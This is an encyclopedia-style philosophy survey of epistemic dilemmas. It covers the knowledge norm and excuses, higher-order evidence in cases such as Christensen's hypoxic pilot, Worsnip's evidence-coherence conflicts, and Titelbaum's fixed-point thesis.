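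Clayton Littlejohn and, in other work, Williamson appeal to excuses. A reasonable person who was trying to comply with the knowledge norm would have believed what the woman believes. She has done something wrong, but with a good excuse, and philosophers who think that she ought to have believed it have mistaken an excuse for a second norm. (Littlejohn has also suggested that rationality only forbids irrational attitudes and never demands a belief. Others keep both norms but rank them or distinguish two senses of "ought".)

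Hughes agrees that the woman has an excuse, and adds that only wrongdoing needs excusing. He objects that an excuse for believing doesn't explain what would be wrong with not believing. Suppose one of the art thieves suspended judgment about whether they had a Brueghel, with no reason to suspect a fake. If the knowledge norm were the only norm, he would have done nothing wrong, which Hughes finds extremely counterintuitive.

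A defender of the excuses view can reply that the thief complies with the only norm there is but deserves blame for how he does it. Similarly, a driver who goes through a traffic light without looking, when it happens to be green, has not run a red light, but we still blame her. But this comparison supports Hughes, because careless driving is itself an offense.

Lasonen-Aarnio's explanation also doesn't easily account for isolated lapses. If the thief normally responds well to evidence but suspends judgment once, on a whim, his general dispositions may be good even though his response to this evidence is poor. So the case for some norm that favors believing in line with the evidence looks stronger than the case for treating truth as a requirement.

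### Whether a misled believer shows any defect

Christensen accepts other epistemic dilemmas but sets this one aside. He allows that a person with excellent but misleading evidence may violate some external norm against false belief, but says that this doesn't reflect badly on her in any way. He compares her to a nurse who unknowingly gives a patient poison, which doesn't reflect badly on the nurse either. Dilemmas worry Christensen because every response falls short of the standards that seem to describe a well-functioning agent.

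Hughes can accept that the woman shows no defect. He agrees that we should go on trusting a thief who believes he has a Brueghel, since abnormal circumstances caused the mistake. But he distinguishes irrationality, which reflects poorly on a person's cognitive dispositions, from a violation of the knowledge norm, which may show only that those dispositions produced a bad result on this occasion. The nurse's case fits this distinction. A colleague who had seen the swap would tell him, correctly, that he shouldn't give the patient that bottle, even though he had done nothing to be ashamed of.

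In his guide, Hughes also argues that people who accept dilemmas about higher-order evidence have little reason to reject this one. Christensen thinks that the pilot Aisha breaks a requirement of logic, even though the evidence about her altitude misleads her about what logic requires and ignoring that evidence would be more irrational. Christensen therefore cannot object to the truth norm that misleading evidence can hide what it demands, or that complying with it would sometimes be irrational.

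This is a good reply to those two arguments, but Christensen has another. He says that incoherence like Aisha's generally marks an imperfection in a thinker, and that a false belief with good evidence behind it does not. Unlike Aisha's, the woman's beliefs fit together perfectly and are wrong only because of what a thief did overnight. Hughes acknowledges that one can consistently accept Aisha's dilemma and reject the woman's, although he finds it more natural to accept or reject both.

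### Norms for beliefs and norms for believers

Williamson approaches the same conflict by considering what beliefs are for. He suggests that they have the function of supplying an animal with truths to act on. A thirsty animal that believes there is a pool by the trees will go there, but it will find the pool only if the belief is true. A false belief is therefore defective, even in a creature that has no duties, just as a heart that cannot pump blood is defective whether or not anyone is responsible for it.

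This standard cannot produce a dilemma by itself, because an animal without beliefs has no defective ones. But an animal that formed no beliefs about water would have trouble finding any, so its system for forming beliefs would be defective. Williamson compares such a system to a communication system. When lightning garbles a signal, the failure is local, and the system may be undamaged. When the system garbles too many signals or too often receives none, the failure is global. Similarly, a belief that falls short of knowledge is a local failure, while a mind that forms too many such beliefs, or too few beliefs of any kind, fails globally.

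The levels can conflict. The woman with the mug forms beliefs in a way that usually gives her knowledge, but in her unusual circumstances it gives her a false belief. The author's careful research also leads to a false belief, in ordinary circumstances. The woman feels no tension, but someone who knows about the theft may feel ambivalent, because the woman was fooled even though she did as well as anyone could.

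This is not yet enough for a dilemma, which requires two norms that both apply to what the woman does on this occasion. A general disposition can survive an exception, so if she suspended judgment just this once, she might avoid the false belief and remain a good believer overall.

Williamson illustrates such norms with a gardener who should water her plants if and only if they need it. She has to rely on her evidence, so she should also water them if she has good evidence that they need it, and refrain if she has good evidence that they don't. Good evidence need not be conclusive, and Williamson suggests that a probability of 80% may be enough. Suppose her evidence makes it 80% likely that the plants need water, but they don't. She then breaks the original norm if she waters them and the norm about evidence if she refrains.

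Williamson objects that someone who keeps only the norm about evidence loses sight of the purpose of both norms, which is for the plants to flourish. Keeping only that norm also starts a regress. If the gardener should go by her evidence about the plants instead of their actual needs, then by the same reasoning she should go by her evidence about her evidence, and so on. Keeping only the original norm is also problematic, because a gardener who lazily ignores good evidence that her plants are dry has failed in some way, even if they had enough water.

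Giving the gardener some discretion doesn't remove the conflict either. She might be required to water parched plants, forbidden to water waterlogged ones, and free to choose in between. This avoids a conflict when her evidence is only slightly misleading, but not when her plants are waterlogged and she has good evidence that they are parched.

Williamson concedes that these are not typical dilemmas, because the gardener is unaware of the conflict, but he thinks they have the same basic structure. He warns that when someone complies with a correct norm but ignores her evidence, we feel that she has done something wrong and may mistakenly blame the norm. This could explain why the truth norm seems not to bind the woman with the mug, but it doesn't show that the norm does bind her. To support the norm, Williamson argues that false beliefs cannot serve the function of belief. But a thing can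 fail to serve its function without anyone breaking a requirement, as a weak heart does, so his account establishes a conflict between standards more firmly than a conflict between duties.

### When a bad habit leads to knowledge

The levels can also conflict in the opposite way. If Williamson's mathematician ignores her colleagues' mistaken criticism and relies on her understanding of the proof, she may know that it is valid. But she would know this only because she tends to ignore well-qualified critics, a habit that will usually lead her into error. Lasonen-Aarnio calls such cases "unreasonable knowledge".

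In *Collateral Conflicts and Epistemic Norms*, Carter calls a conflict "collateral" when success in a particular case requires bad general dispositions. He calls the preface case "oblative" because it is the reverse, where good general dispositions require failure in a particular case. He takes no position on whether either kind is a full dilemma, but he argues that collateral conflicts are rare. One example is a brain in a vat that has illusory experiences of the world but is too sceptical to form any belief about whether it is a brain in a vat. Its scepticism keeps it from forming a false belief, but such thorough sceptics are uncommon.

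Collateral conflicts would be much more common if the mathematician's case were one. Some philosophers deny that it is because they think her colleagues' testimony destroys her knowledge, so she fails at both levels. Carter prefers a proposal by Ernest Sosa, on which she succeeds at both. Sosa thinks that people who inquire out of curiosity in fields such as mathematics and philosophy aim to gain knowledge first-hand, much as crossword enthusiasts want to solve the puzzle themselves rather than copy the published answers. Carter concludes that the mathematician may reconsider her proof when her colleagues object, but shouldn't revise her belief merely on their word.

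He adds that if Sosa is right, a different conflict is common. A philosophy student might take her teacher's word on whether an argument is sound when she should work it out for herself. She gains knowledge but breaks a norm about how to inquire. This is not a dilemma, since she could have satisfied both norms by doing the work.

The crossword comparison supports less than Carter needs. A solver who refuses to look up the answers would still be silly to remain sure of her own answer after the puzzle's editor told her it was wrong. Carter accepts that the mathematician could also disregard the word of a superintelligence that she regards as infallible. But she would then believe that the proof is valid, that the superintelligence says it is not, and that the superintelligence is never wrong, and these beliefs cannot all be true. Wanting to find the answer herself doesn't entitle her to disregard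 evidence that she has failed to find it. Either she still knows that the proof is valid, despite her bad habit of disregarding such evidence, or she no longer knows it because of her colleagues' testimony.

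## When there is evidence that one's own reasoning is faulty

Like the mathematician whose colleagues dispute her proof, Christensen's pilot, Aisha, gets misleading evidence that she has reasoned badly. Her deduction is short enough to set out in full. In the case he calls "Logic in Flight", her copilot, whom she has good reason to trust, tells her two things:

- A: Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't.
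- B: Either Kayla was born in May, or Layla and Lola both were.

From these she concludes:

- P: Karla wasn't born in May unless Layla was.

To check the inference, suppose that Karla was born in May. By A, Kayla wasn't. That rules out the first possibility in B, so Layla and Lola were both born in May. Therefore, if Karla was born in May, Layla was too, which is another way of putting P.

Aisha then sees from her instruments that she is high enough to suffer from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs such reasoning without the person noticing. It has often led her to make spectacular mistakes with confidence. Her copilot, an expert logician who is wearing an oxygen mask, tells her that A and B do not entail P. He is wrong, but she can hardly use her deduction to show this, since he is questioning that very deduction.

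### The price of each response

Suppose Aisha has a credence of 0.97 in each premise, which leaves each a 0.03 chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 0.06, which it reaches if they are never false together. Her credence that both are true should therefore be at least 0.94. Since P is true whenever both premises are, her credence in P should also be at least 0.94.

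In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen gives figures for an earlier version of the case. Alicia reasons from the same premises after someone has slipped her a drug. People under its influence who reach high credences by this kind of reasoning are wrong 30% of the time, and Alicia's own record is no better. Christensen thinks her credence in P should fall from 0.99 to about 0.7. She should treat herself as a kind of measuring device and ask how often a reading like hers is correct, without relying on the reasoning behind it.

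If Aisha also drops to 0.7 in P and keeps her credences in the premises, she is 0.24 below the minimum. Philosophers since Frank Ramsey have used bets to show what is wrong with such credences. Suppose Aisha pays $97 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true and $97 for a ticket worth $100 if B is true. She also sells, for $70, a ticket worth $100 if P is true. These prices are fair according to her credences, and she has spent $124 overall. If both premises are true, she collects $200 but has to pay out $100 on P, so she loses $24. If either premise is false, she collects at most $100 and again loses at least $24. Someone who knows some logic can therefore make a sure profit from her without knowing anyone's birthday.

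Staying confident has a different drawback. Someone who pays $99 for a ticket worth $100 if her conclusion is right, and does this for each conclusion she reaches under Alicia's drug, will win seven times in ten and lose an average of $29 a ticket. P is one of the good conclusions, but to Alicia it feels the same as the bad ones.

Aisha could restore coherence by doubting her premises instead. With a credence of 0.7 in P, her credences in A and B could add up to at most 1.7, for example 0.85 each. But hypoxia gives her no reason to think that she misheard her copilot or that he was misinformed about the birthdays. She would be disregarding good testimony only to make her credences coherent.

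### The drugged detective

The trouble might seem to come from the strictness of deductive logic. Christensen therefore adds a detective, Bao, who concludes late one evening that Jocko committed a crime, because Jocko's guilt is an extremely good explanation of the forensic evidence. Bao then learns that someone has slipped them a drug that badly distorts this kind of reasoning 99% of the time. This is one of the rare occasions when it has no effect, but Bao doesn't know that. (In a less exotic version, a colleague tells Bao that the judgments they make in the evening have a terrible record.)

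Kevin McCain has stressed that the best explanation has to account for all of a person's evidence, and Bao's now includes the report about the drug. Christensen replies that Jocko's guilt is still part of the best explanation, since a second detective with the whole file, including the report that Bao was drugged, would easily see that Jocko did it.

The case of the second detective also shows how unusual this kind of evidence is. Everyone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall loses the same reason to think the wall is red, but the news about the drug gives only Bao a reason for doubt.

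Christensen allows that the conflict may be less clear here than in Aisha's case. No theorem sets a minimum credence for the best explanation, so a critic could say that the forensic evidence permits some doubt. It would be harder to claim that the forensic evidence permits as much doubt as a 99% failure rate warrants.

### Standing by sound reasoning

Some philosophers think that Aisha should remain confident of P because her reasoning was sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes two versions of this view. On the first, which Lasonen-Aarnio defended in 2014 and Brian Weatherson has also defended, Aisha should be confident of P while thinking that her evidence probably doesn't support it. This violates the enkratic requirement, which is not to hold an attitude while believing that one ought not to hold it. On the second, she should dismiss the warning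 and remain confident both that P is true and that her evidence supports it.

Tal, in *Is Higher-Order Evidence Evidence?*, offers an argument for dismissing such warnings. If Aisha reasoned correctly, the warning is misleading. If she reasoned badly, her original evidence already requires her to correct the mistake, so the warning adds nothing. But the same argument applies to a smoke alarm. If there is no fire, the alarm is misleading, and if there is one, people already have a reason to leave. The alarm is useful because the people in the building can't tell whether there is a fire. Tal could answer that Aisha, unlike them, already has all the evidence she needs. She does, but she has good reason to think she can't use it properly.

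The usual complaint is that standing firm is dogmatic. A more precise one is that Aisha, having inferred P from her beliefs A and B, could notice that she came to believe P and conclude that hypoxia did not affect her reasoning today. Hughes finds this inference objectionably circular but can't see how someone who lets her keep her belief could object to it.

Sophie Horowitz points out that the problem grows with repetition. Suppose that hypoxic pilots get one type of fuel calculation right only half the time. Aisha starts out 1% confident that she is immune, in which case she would always get it right. She makes ten such calculations on ten flights, stands by each answer, and so counts all ten as correct. A pilot who was not immune would have one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right. By this reckoning, Aisha should now be about 91% confident that she is immune, although she has never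 checked an answer against the fuel left in the tank.

A defender could let Aisha keep her belief in P but forbid her to use it in this inference, though that would be a strange restriction. In *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence*, Smithies states the general principle that if it is rational to believe something, it is rational to use it as a premise. Lasonen-Aarnio's later idea is that a stubborn pilot may have knowledge but shows a bad disposition in holding on to it. This explains why we criticize her, but it doesn't explain why she shouldn't use what she knows to work out that she is immune.

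### Deferring to the warning

Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that evidence of this kind defeats the evidence it concerns. If he is right, Aisha's evidence no longer supports P once she receives the warning, and she does nothing wrong by losing confidence. Simion's view that such warnings are undercutting defeaters implies something similar.

It is hard to say how the warning weakens the support for P. Smithies compares it with the red light, which weakens the support for thinking that the wall is red because the wall would now look red whatever its color. Nothing similar happens to P, because the premises still entail it, and adding another premise cannot change that, even the premise that hypoxia caused Aisha to botch the deduction. Her evidence for A and B is as good as it was, so the probability of P is still at least 0.94. Smithies agrees that she shouldn't remain confident, but denies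 that this is because she has lost evidence. His argument assumes that evidential support obeys the laws of probability. Feldman could reject that assumption, but he would then have to deny that valid deduction always preserves the support that the premises had.

Deferring also seems to permit bad reasoning. If it rained, the street is wet, but inferring from a wet street that it rained is a fallacy, since someone may have washed the street. Hughes points out that a person might have strong but misleading evidence that this is a rational way to reason. If she should always defer to such evidence, she could commit the fallacy and still be perfectly rational.

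Deferring to higher-order evidence faces a further problem when that evidence is against deferring. Suppose that Aisha follows the rule that her beliefs should match her higher-order evidence about what it is rational to believe, and a respected philosopher gives her good reason to think the rule is false. If she may ignore this evidence, it is unclear why she must heed the warning about hypoxia. If she respects it and gives up the rule, then following the rule has required her to stop following it. People can get misleading evidence about almost anything, so it is hard to deny that they can get it about the rule. Christensen has replied elsewhere that a true rule can bind people who have good reason to doubt it. On this view, Aisha should go on deferring while doubting that she should, which is the kind of mismatch that deferring was supposed to prevent.

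Lasonen-Aarnio argued in 2014 that there is no good way to repair the rules. Building in exceptions doesn't help, because someone could have misleading evidence about the rule with its exceptions. Ranking the rules leads to an endless hierarchy unless one rule at the top is immune to doubt. A master rule that specified the right response to every situation would be too complicated to grasp, and it would also have to be immune to doubt. She asks why, if some rule has to be immune, it can't be the ordinary rules that supported the original belief.

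A partial answer is that Aisha has evidence that she applied the rules of logic badly, but no evidence against the rules themselves. Her case differs from that of a student whose teacher tells him that a basic form of valid inference is invalid. A more cautious view would require people to heed warnings about their performance but let them ignore warnings about the basic rules. This fits our reaction to Aisha better than unlimited deference does, but someone taught bad logic by a trusted expert doesn't seem much more to blame than a hypoxic pilot.

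Even unlimited deference may not avoid dilemmas. David Alexander imagined a person with compelling evidence that believing a claim, disbelieving it, and suspending judgment on it would each be irrational for her. If her attitudes must match her higher-order evidence, all three responses are forbidden.

### Two ideals that both bind

Christensen holds that Aisha does better to heed the warning, but that she still breaks a requirement of logic in doing so. This view keeps both demands, and Hughes thinks that accepting dilemmas in this way avoids the costs of the other two views. On this view, Aisha may not dismiss the warning, so she may not infer that she is immune. Someone with misleading evidence in favor of a fallacy is not perfectly rational if she commits it, because logic still forbids it. When the evidence counts against deferring, a person is required both to continue deferring and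 to stop.

This is less of an advantage than it sounds, because the view still implies that people can be rationally required to commit fallacies. It adds that they are irrational if they do, but that will not reassure a philosopher who found the requirement incredible. The view does explain why Aisha's situation seems bad in two ways, whereas each of its rivals has to argue that one of them is only apparent.

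Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, raises a similar case against Christensen. Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, writes down a flawless proof of a logical truth and then learns that someone had given her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning. Skipper objects that the claim that she must violate some ideal doesn't tell us which one, although it seems clear that she should become less certain of her theorem. If Christensen adds that she should violate the ideal of logic, Skipper finds it hard to see how this differs from saying that ideal rationality doesn't require logical certainty at all.

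Christensen answers the first point by saying that nobody has a formula for weighing a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data either. This is a fair defense of leaving the weighing unexplained. But a scientist who rightly prefers the less simple theory has done nothing irrational, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that Aisha's best response is flawed.

The second point can be tested by comparing Aisha with a pilot who drew the same conclusion at sea level and has no reason to doubt it. On Skipper's view, both can be ideally rational. On Christensen's, only the pilot at sea level can be, because Aisha's credences don't fit together. So the views do differ, and the question is whether Aisha's incoherence is a defect in her thinking or only the result of getting misleading evidence. Incoherence does mark an imperfection, as Christensen says, when the thinker could have noticed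 and removed it at no cost, but Aisha could remove hers only by ignoring the warning or disregarding good testimony. (A third reading comes from Knoks (2021), in *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, who treats the ideals as defeasible requirements and so avoids a dilemma.)

### Standards for ideal and non-ideal thinkers

Several philosophers accept both verdicts on Aisha but judge each correct by a different standard. Joshua DiPaolo holds that an ideal thinker should ignore warnings about her reasoning, while the rest of us should heed them because we are imperfect. The rationale is that someone who always reasons perfectly already believes what her evidence supports, so heeding a warning could only lead her away from it.

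Skipper replies that even if Dr. Smart never makes a mistake in deductive reasoning, she shouldn't be certain of this, because how reliable her mind is and whether a drug has affected it are empirical questions. If she learned that she had probably been drugged and carried on regardless, she would be as dogmatic as anyone else who did so. Her confidence should depend on her evidence about her abilities, which can be imperfect even when the abilities themselves are perfect.

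Smithies answers that an ideal thinker who gets such a warning should doubt how she arrived at her belief but not the belief itself. He compares her to a philanthropist who knows that he is right to give to charity but has misleading evidence that he does it for selfish reasons. The philanthropist can coherently think that he is doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. Skipper objects that Dr. Smart would have to think that her proof is probably flawed and that she was lucky to reach a true conclusion anyway. If the same thing happened with a hundred proofs, she would have to believe in a hundred strokes of luck. Smithies replies that people sometimes do have strong evidence of a coincidence.

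The philanthropist is a poor comparison for an ordinary pilot. He can tell that the charity does good without examining his motives, but Aisha can tell that P is true only by using the reasoning she has cause to doubt. An ideal thinker might be different if she could see logical truths directly. But it isn't obvious why a drug that gives her reason to doubt her proofs wouldn't also give her reason to doubt that ability.

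Miriam Schoenfield's version relies on a distinction between the best plan to follow and the best plan to make. Someone who has to leave the house at 10:30 but always runs half an hour late should plan to leave at 10, although leaving at 10:30 would be the best plan if she could stick to it. Similarly, the best plan to follow may be to believe whatever one's first-order evidence supports, while the best plan to make may be to lose confidence after a warning. This applies to anyone who rationally believes that she is fallible, however well she actually reasons, so it covers even Dr. Smart, who is infallible.

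Horowitz raised two difficulties. If good consequences make a plan rational, then "have a sandwich before difficult reasoning" looks like a rule of rationality. The best plan may also vary from person to person. For example, an anxious pilot who sees signs of hypoxia everywhere might form more accurate beliefs if she planned to ignore them.

Christensen objects more generally to dividing the standards. Each of these views implies that it would, in one sense, be perfectly rational for Aisha to dismiss the warning, which he finds hard to accept. They also mean that she must fall short of one standard or the other. How serious this is depends on whether the ideal standard requires anything of her. A chess player who is short of time may sensibly take a draw because she can't trust her calculations, even though a perfect player would have seen a win. She falls short of perfect play without breaking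 any requirement. If ideal rationality is like perfect play, Aisha can do everything required of her. Christensen could still say that her beliefs are imperfect, but since he doesn't blame her for them, he and his opponents would disagree about little.

Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, instead attributes the division to language. He argues that "ought" refers to different things in different contexts, so different answers to how Aisha ought to respond can each be true in some context. The two answers would then not contradict each other, just as two people in different cities can both be right when one says "it is raining here" and the other says "it isn't raining here". But someone who knows both answers may still want to know which one Aisha should act on.

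### Having a justification and believing on its basis

Epistemologists distinguish propositional justification, which a person has when her evidence supports a claim, from doxastic justification, which she has when she also bases her belief properly on that evidence. A baseball fan who has excellent evidence that his team will win the championship, but believes it out of wishful thinking, has only propositional justification. Smithies and Paul Silva argue, in different ways, that Aisha loses only doxastic justification, because her evidence still supports P but the warning prevents her from properly basing a belief on it.

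Silva points out that it would be irrational for a pilot in Aisha's situation to rely on a fuel calculation she has reason to distrust, which suggests that she doesn't know the result. Silva thinks the best explanation is that she can't hold the belief in a justified way, even though her evidence supports it.

Smithies argues that a belief is properly based on evidence only if the believer is disposed to respond to changes in what the evidence supports. A pilot who ignores the warning about hypoxia would also ignore his copilot if he made a routine slip on another day and the copilot pointed it out, and he would then be wrong. Because the same stubbornness explains both responses, his belief that he has enough fuel isn't properly based on his evidence even on the day when he is right. Smithies concludes that the stubborn pilot never knew he had enough fuel. A more open-minded pilot does know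 this until the warning arrives, and loses the knowledge by giving up the belief.

It is surprising that a pilot could lack knowledge before anyone has challenged him, just because he would have reacted badly to a challenge. Smithies makes this easier to accept by noting that someone who believed Fermat's Last Theorem out of wishful thinking would not know it, although her belief could not be false. But the pilot did the calculation correctly, which is a much better basis for belief than a wish, and his stubbornness arguably affects only what he does afterwards.

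Skipper objects that if a person has a justification for a belief, she should be able, in principle, to hold the belief on that basis. The baseball fan could do so by attending to his evidence, but Aisha can't, because her evidence is itself the obstacle. Smithies rejects the principle. He imagines a drug that temporarily prevents people from basing any attitude properly on their evidence, and says it would not change what their evidence supports. That seems right, but the drug damages people's ability to base attitudes on evidence, as wishful thinking does. Aisha's ability may be intact, so the example doesn't show that evidence could support a belief while making it impossible to hold the belief properly.

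The distinction also does not remove the dilemma by itself. Aisha can't believe P with doxastic justification. She can't suspend judgment with it either, because on Smithies's account her evidence supports believing P rather than suspending judgment. Disbelieving P would be even worse, so she can't hold any of the three attitudes with justification. Smithies therefore adds an account of non-ideal rationality to explain why she should give up her belief, which raises the questions about dividing the standards again.

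### Setting evidence aside

In 2019 Horowitz proposed that Aisha can be fully rational in losing confidence even though her total evidence supports P. On this proposal, rational belief depends on the thinker's perspective, and taking the right perspective can mean setting aside some of the evidence. Rationality therefore does not always require believing what one's total evidence supports.

Christensen uses an example to work out exactly what people should bracket. Two friends calculate their shares of a restaurant bill and get different answers. Neither may simply assume that their own calculation was right. But suppose one of them knows that the other is bad at sums with sevens in them, and the bill contains three sevens. That is a good reason to give the other's answer less weight, so the friend who knows this shouldn't set aside the figures on the bill altogether. Christensen concludes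 that the friends should instead set aside the direct bearing of the figures on the answer. Likewise, Alicia may take account of the fact that she reasoned about birthdays, but may not rely on the fact that A and B support P.

Thomas Kelly has objected that bracketing makes rationality too easy. Someone could botch her reasoning, receive a warning, set the botched reasoning aside and then count as rational. Christensen replies that she is still less rational than someone who did every step properly, even if both have the same credence. This seems right about the two people, but it leaves open whether anything is wrong with the credence they share.

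Bracketing also leaves Aisha with the same credences as before. She has no reason to set aside her copilot's testimony about the birthdays, so she keeps her credences of 0.97 in the premises. If she brackets their bearing on P and lowers her credence in P to 0.7, the bookmaker can still take $24 from her. Christensen therefore thinks the proposal leaves out what is wrong with her beliefs. Horowitz herself suggests that we may ultimately want to say Aisha violates a requirement to reason well, which would bring the conflict back.

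People also can't bracket all of their reasoning. Aisha can bracket her deduction because the warning covers moderately complex reasoning, but not the simple thought that she is probably hypoxic and shouldn't trust the deduction. If she had reason to doubt all of her reasoning, she would have to use some of it to conclude that she should doubt it. The problem is therefore partly about how far people may trust their own minds. In Schmidt and Grajner's collection, Grajner connects epistemic dilemmas and higher-order evidence with intellectual self-trust, and Andy Mueller asks whether higher-order evidence is evidence for such dilemmas at all.

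### Whether logic governs beliefs or reasoning

Skipper would end the conflict by giving up one of the two demands. Many theories of rational belief imply that an ideally rational person would be certain of every logical truth. Skipper thinks Dr. Smart's case shows this is false, since even a perfect reasoner should sometimes doubt a theorem she has proved. He tentatively suggests that logic restricts how people may reason but does not significantly restrict which combinations of beliefs they may have. On this view, Aisha has an entirely faultless response, because she reasons validly at first and commits no fallacy when she loses confidence.

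Skipper argues that limiting the traditional ideal to people who have no evidence about their own reliability doesn't save it. Such people would have no grounds for certainty that they never make logical mistakes, so they too should leave some room for doubt.

For his suggestion to work, Skipper has to explain what is wrong with a pilot at sea level who has the same credences as Aisha but has received no warning. This pilot understands the proof, has no reason to distrust it, and still gives P a credence of 0.7. She hasn't reasoned fallaciously, because she has drawn no conclusion. Skipper can say that she fails to proportion her beliefs to her evidence, a requirement he accepts. But Aisha has the same premises, which entail the same conclusion. To fault this pilot but not Aisha, he has to say that the warning changes what Aisha's evidence supports, and so reject Smithies's argument that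 it doesn't change the probability of P. Titelbaum's fixed-point thesis, that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves irrational, is in tension with this, because it limits how far a warning could make it rational to be wrong about what one should believe.

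## Conflicts between following the evidence and being coherent

Some epistemic norms apply to beliefs one at a time. If someone knows what climate scientists have found but still believes that people are not warming the planet, that belief alone violates the norm to believe what one's evidence supports. Other norms apply to combinations. For example, nobody should believe both that a shop is open and that it is closed. The enkratic requirement is one of these norms. It forbids holding an attitude while believing that one ought not to hold it. Philosophers call this combination akratic, after the Greek word for weakness of will.

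A person can obey one kind of norm and break the other. The climate denier's beliefs may be perfectly consistent, and she may sincerely think that the evidence is on her side. Worsnip (2018), in *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence*, argued for something more troubling, which is that following the evidence can sometimes require a person to be incoherent. The argument relies on three claims:

1. A person's total evidence can support an attitude and also support believing that it does not support that attitude.
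2. People ought to have the attitudes that their total evidence supports.
3. People ought not to combine an attitude with the belief that their evidence does not support it.

If a person's evidence misleads her in this way about what it supports, the evidence norm requires her to have both the attitude and the belief that her evidence doesn't support that attitude. The coherence norm forbids this combination. So if people can always do everything they ought to do, the three claims cannot all be true.

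Knoks shows that we need a further assumption to conclude from this that someone both ought and ought not to have the attitude, because the coherence norm forbids only combining the attitude with the belief. The assumption is that if she ought to believe something, and ought to drop the attitude if she believes it, then she ought to drop the attitude. Even without it, she faces three demands and can meet at most two of them: to hold the belief, to have the attitude, and not to combine the two.

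### Miss Marple's mistake

In *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*, Worsnip returns to an example from the 2018 paper. Miss Marple, a detective famously good at assessing evidence, takes her great-niece Mabel to a mansion where someone has committed a murder. They search the house and find nothing that points to anyone in particular. Marple then makes a rare mistake and tells Mabel that the clues they have seen support believing the vicar did it.

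The clues alone support suspending judgment about whether the vicar is guilty, and Marple's testimony supports believing that the clues point to him. It is harder to tell what the clues and her testimony support together. An expert rarely thinks that the clues point to an innocent man, so Marple's testimony is also some evidence that the vicar is guilty. If that evidence were strong enough, Mabel could believe that he did it, and her beliefs would be coherent.

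Worsnip answers that Marple's verdict bears more directly on what the clues support than on who committed the murder. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, that belief requires a probability of at least 90%, and that clues which support believing someone is guilty make their guilt exactly 90% likely. If an infallible oracle told Mabel that the clues support believing the vicar did it, she could be certain that they do but only 90% confident that he is guilty, because even good clues can mislead. Marple is fallible, so suppose her verdict makes Mabel 95% confident that the clues point to the vicar. Mabel's credence that he is guilty should then be 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86. This is too low for her to believe that he is guilty, although she has enough evidence to believe that the clues support his guilt.

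These figures don't quite produce a conflict. The clues are only part of Mabel's evidence, and if she does the sum herself, she will see that everything she has falls short of 90%. She can then coherently suspend judgment about the vicar. For a conflict, it must be reasonable for her to be wrong about her total evidence, including Marple's verdict. Worsnip concedes that it is hard to prove that any particular version of the case is like this, but argues that some version should be, because the verdict has different weight at the two levels. That is plausible if Mabel has to rely on Marple to tell her what all this adds up to, and less so if she can work it out for herself. (In a paper on the same paradox, Lasonen-Aarnio also argues that evidence can mislead people about what it supports.)

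Mabel's case raises a different question from Aisha's, which was whether to lose confidence in her conclusion after a warning. The enkratic requirement does not settle which attitude Mabel should give up. She could become coherent by believing that the vicar did it or by rejecting Marple's verdict on the clues. Hughes contrasts this requirement with the norm that beliefs about a question should follow higher-order evidence, which requires people to revise those beliefs and not their opinion of the evidence. So one can think that Mabel ought to be coherent without thinking that she ought to defer to Marple.

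### Whether the two levels stay in step

In *Epistemic Oughts and Epistemic Dilemmas*, Simion denies that total evidence can mislead about itself, because evidence about what the evidence supports changes what it supports. If a person has strong evidence that her original evidence is no good, the new evidence defeats the original, and her total evidence no longer supports her belief. If the original evidence is stronger, it defeats the new evidence. For example, a four-year-old's report of seeing a round cube at a friend's house gives his mother no good reason to doubt her grounds for thinking that there are no round cubes. Either way, the total evidence does not support both a belief and the claim that it doesn't support that belief.

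Worsnip objected that anyone who denies that such misleading evidence is possible must hold that nobody can have a justified false belief about what their evidence supports. Simion replies that her view only rules out being justified in falsely believing that one's evidence does *not* support a claim. It still allows a person to be justified in falsely believing that it does.

But Mabel makes that mistake. Her evidence supports suspending judgment, and she falsely believes that it supports the vicar's guilt. Simion's reply therefore seems to allow a conflict in Worsnip's own example. Worsnip adds that a defeater takes away support that a belief had, and there is no support for the vicar's guilt to take away. One might suggest that Marple's verdict instead defeats Mabel's justification for suspending judgment. Worsnip answers that a lack of reasons to suspend judgment wouldn't justify believing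 that the vicar is guilty. Only evidence that he did it could justify that belief, whereas a lack of reasons to believe something is enough to justify suspending judgment.

Marple's verdict is evidence that the vicar did it, as Simion could reply. But this shows only that evidence at one level affects the other, not that the two levels always agree. In the version with ten suspects, the verdict raises the probability that the vicar is guilty from 10% to 86%, which is still not enough.

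Smithies has a more general reason to expect the levels to match. He thinks the structure of evidential support prevents any body of evidence from supporting incoherent attitudes. For example, the same evidence can't make it 90% likely that it will rain and 90% likely that it won't, because the two probabilities must add up to 1. One could also rule out akratic combinations by holding that people can discover by reflection alone what a body of evidence supports, and that no testimony can outweigh the justification this gives them.

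Worsnip calls the idea that such justification can never be defeated "wild". People can also discover many truths of moral philosophy by reflection, if at all, and nobody should be certain of all of those. Worsnip adds that people can be misled about which evidence they have, as well as about what it supports, and reflection alone can't always correct that. According to Hughes, however, Smithies thinks that ideal thinkers can't rationally have false beliefs about what their evidence supports but that the rest of us can. Smithies avoids the dilemma for the rest of us by denying that people should always believe what their evidence supports.

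### The fixed-point thesis

Titelbaum argues in *Rationality's Fixed Point* that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves irrational. The thesis covers only mistakes that a person could in principle correct by reflection. For example, someone who misreads a sentence on a napkin may rationally but falsely believe that it states a requirement of rationality. The thesis doesn't apply to her because her mistake is about the handwriting. But if Titelbaum is right, no teacher or expert, however trustworthy, can make it rational to be wrong about the requirements themselves.

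Titelbaum derives this surprising result from the widely accepted enkratic requirement. Call an attitude permitted if it belongs to at least one combination of attitudes that has no rational flaw, and required if it belongs to every such combination. Suppose that Mabel is required to suspend judgment about the vicar, but permitted to believe that rationality forbids her to suspend judgment. Then some flawless combination includes both that belief and suspending judgment. But this combination is akratic, which the enkratic requirement counts as a rational flaw. Mabel therefore can't be permitted to have the false belief.

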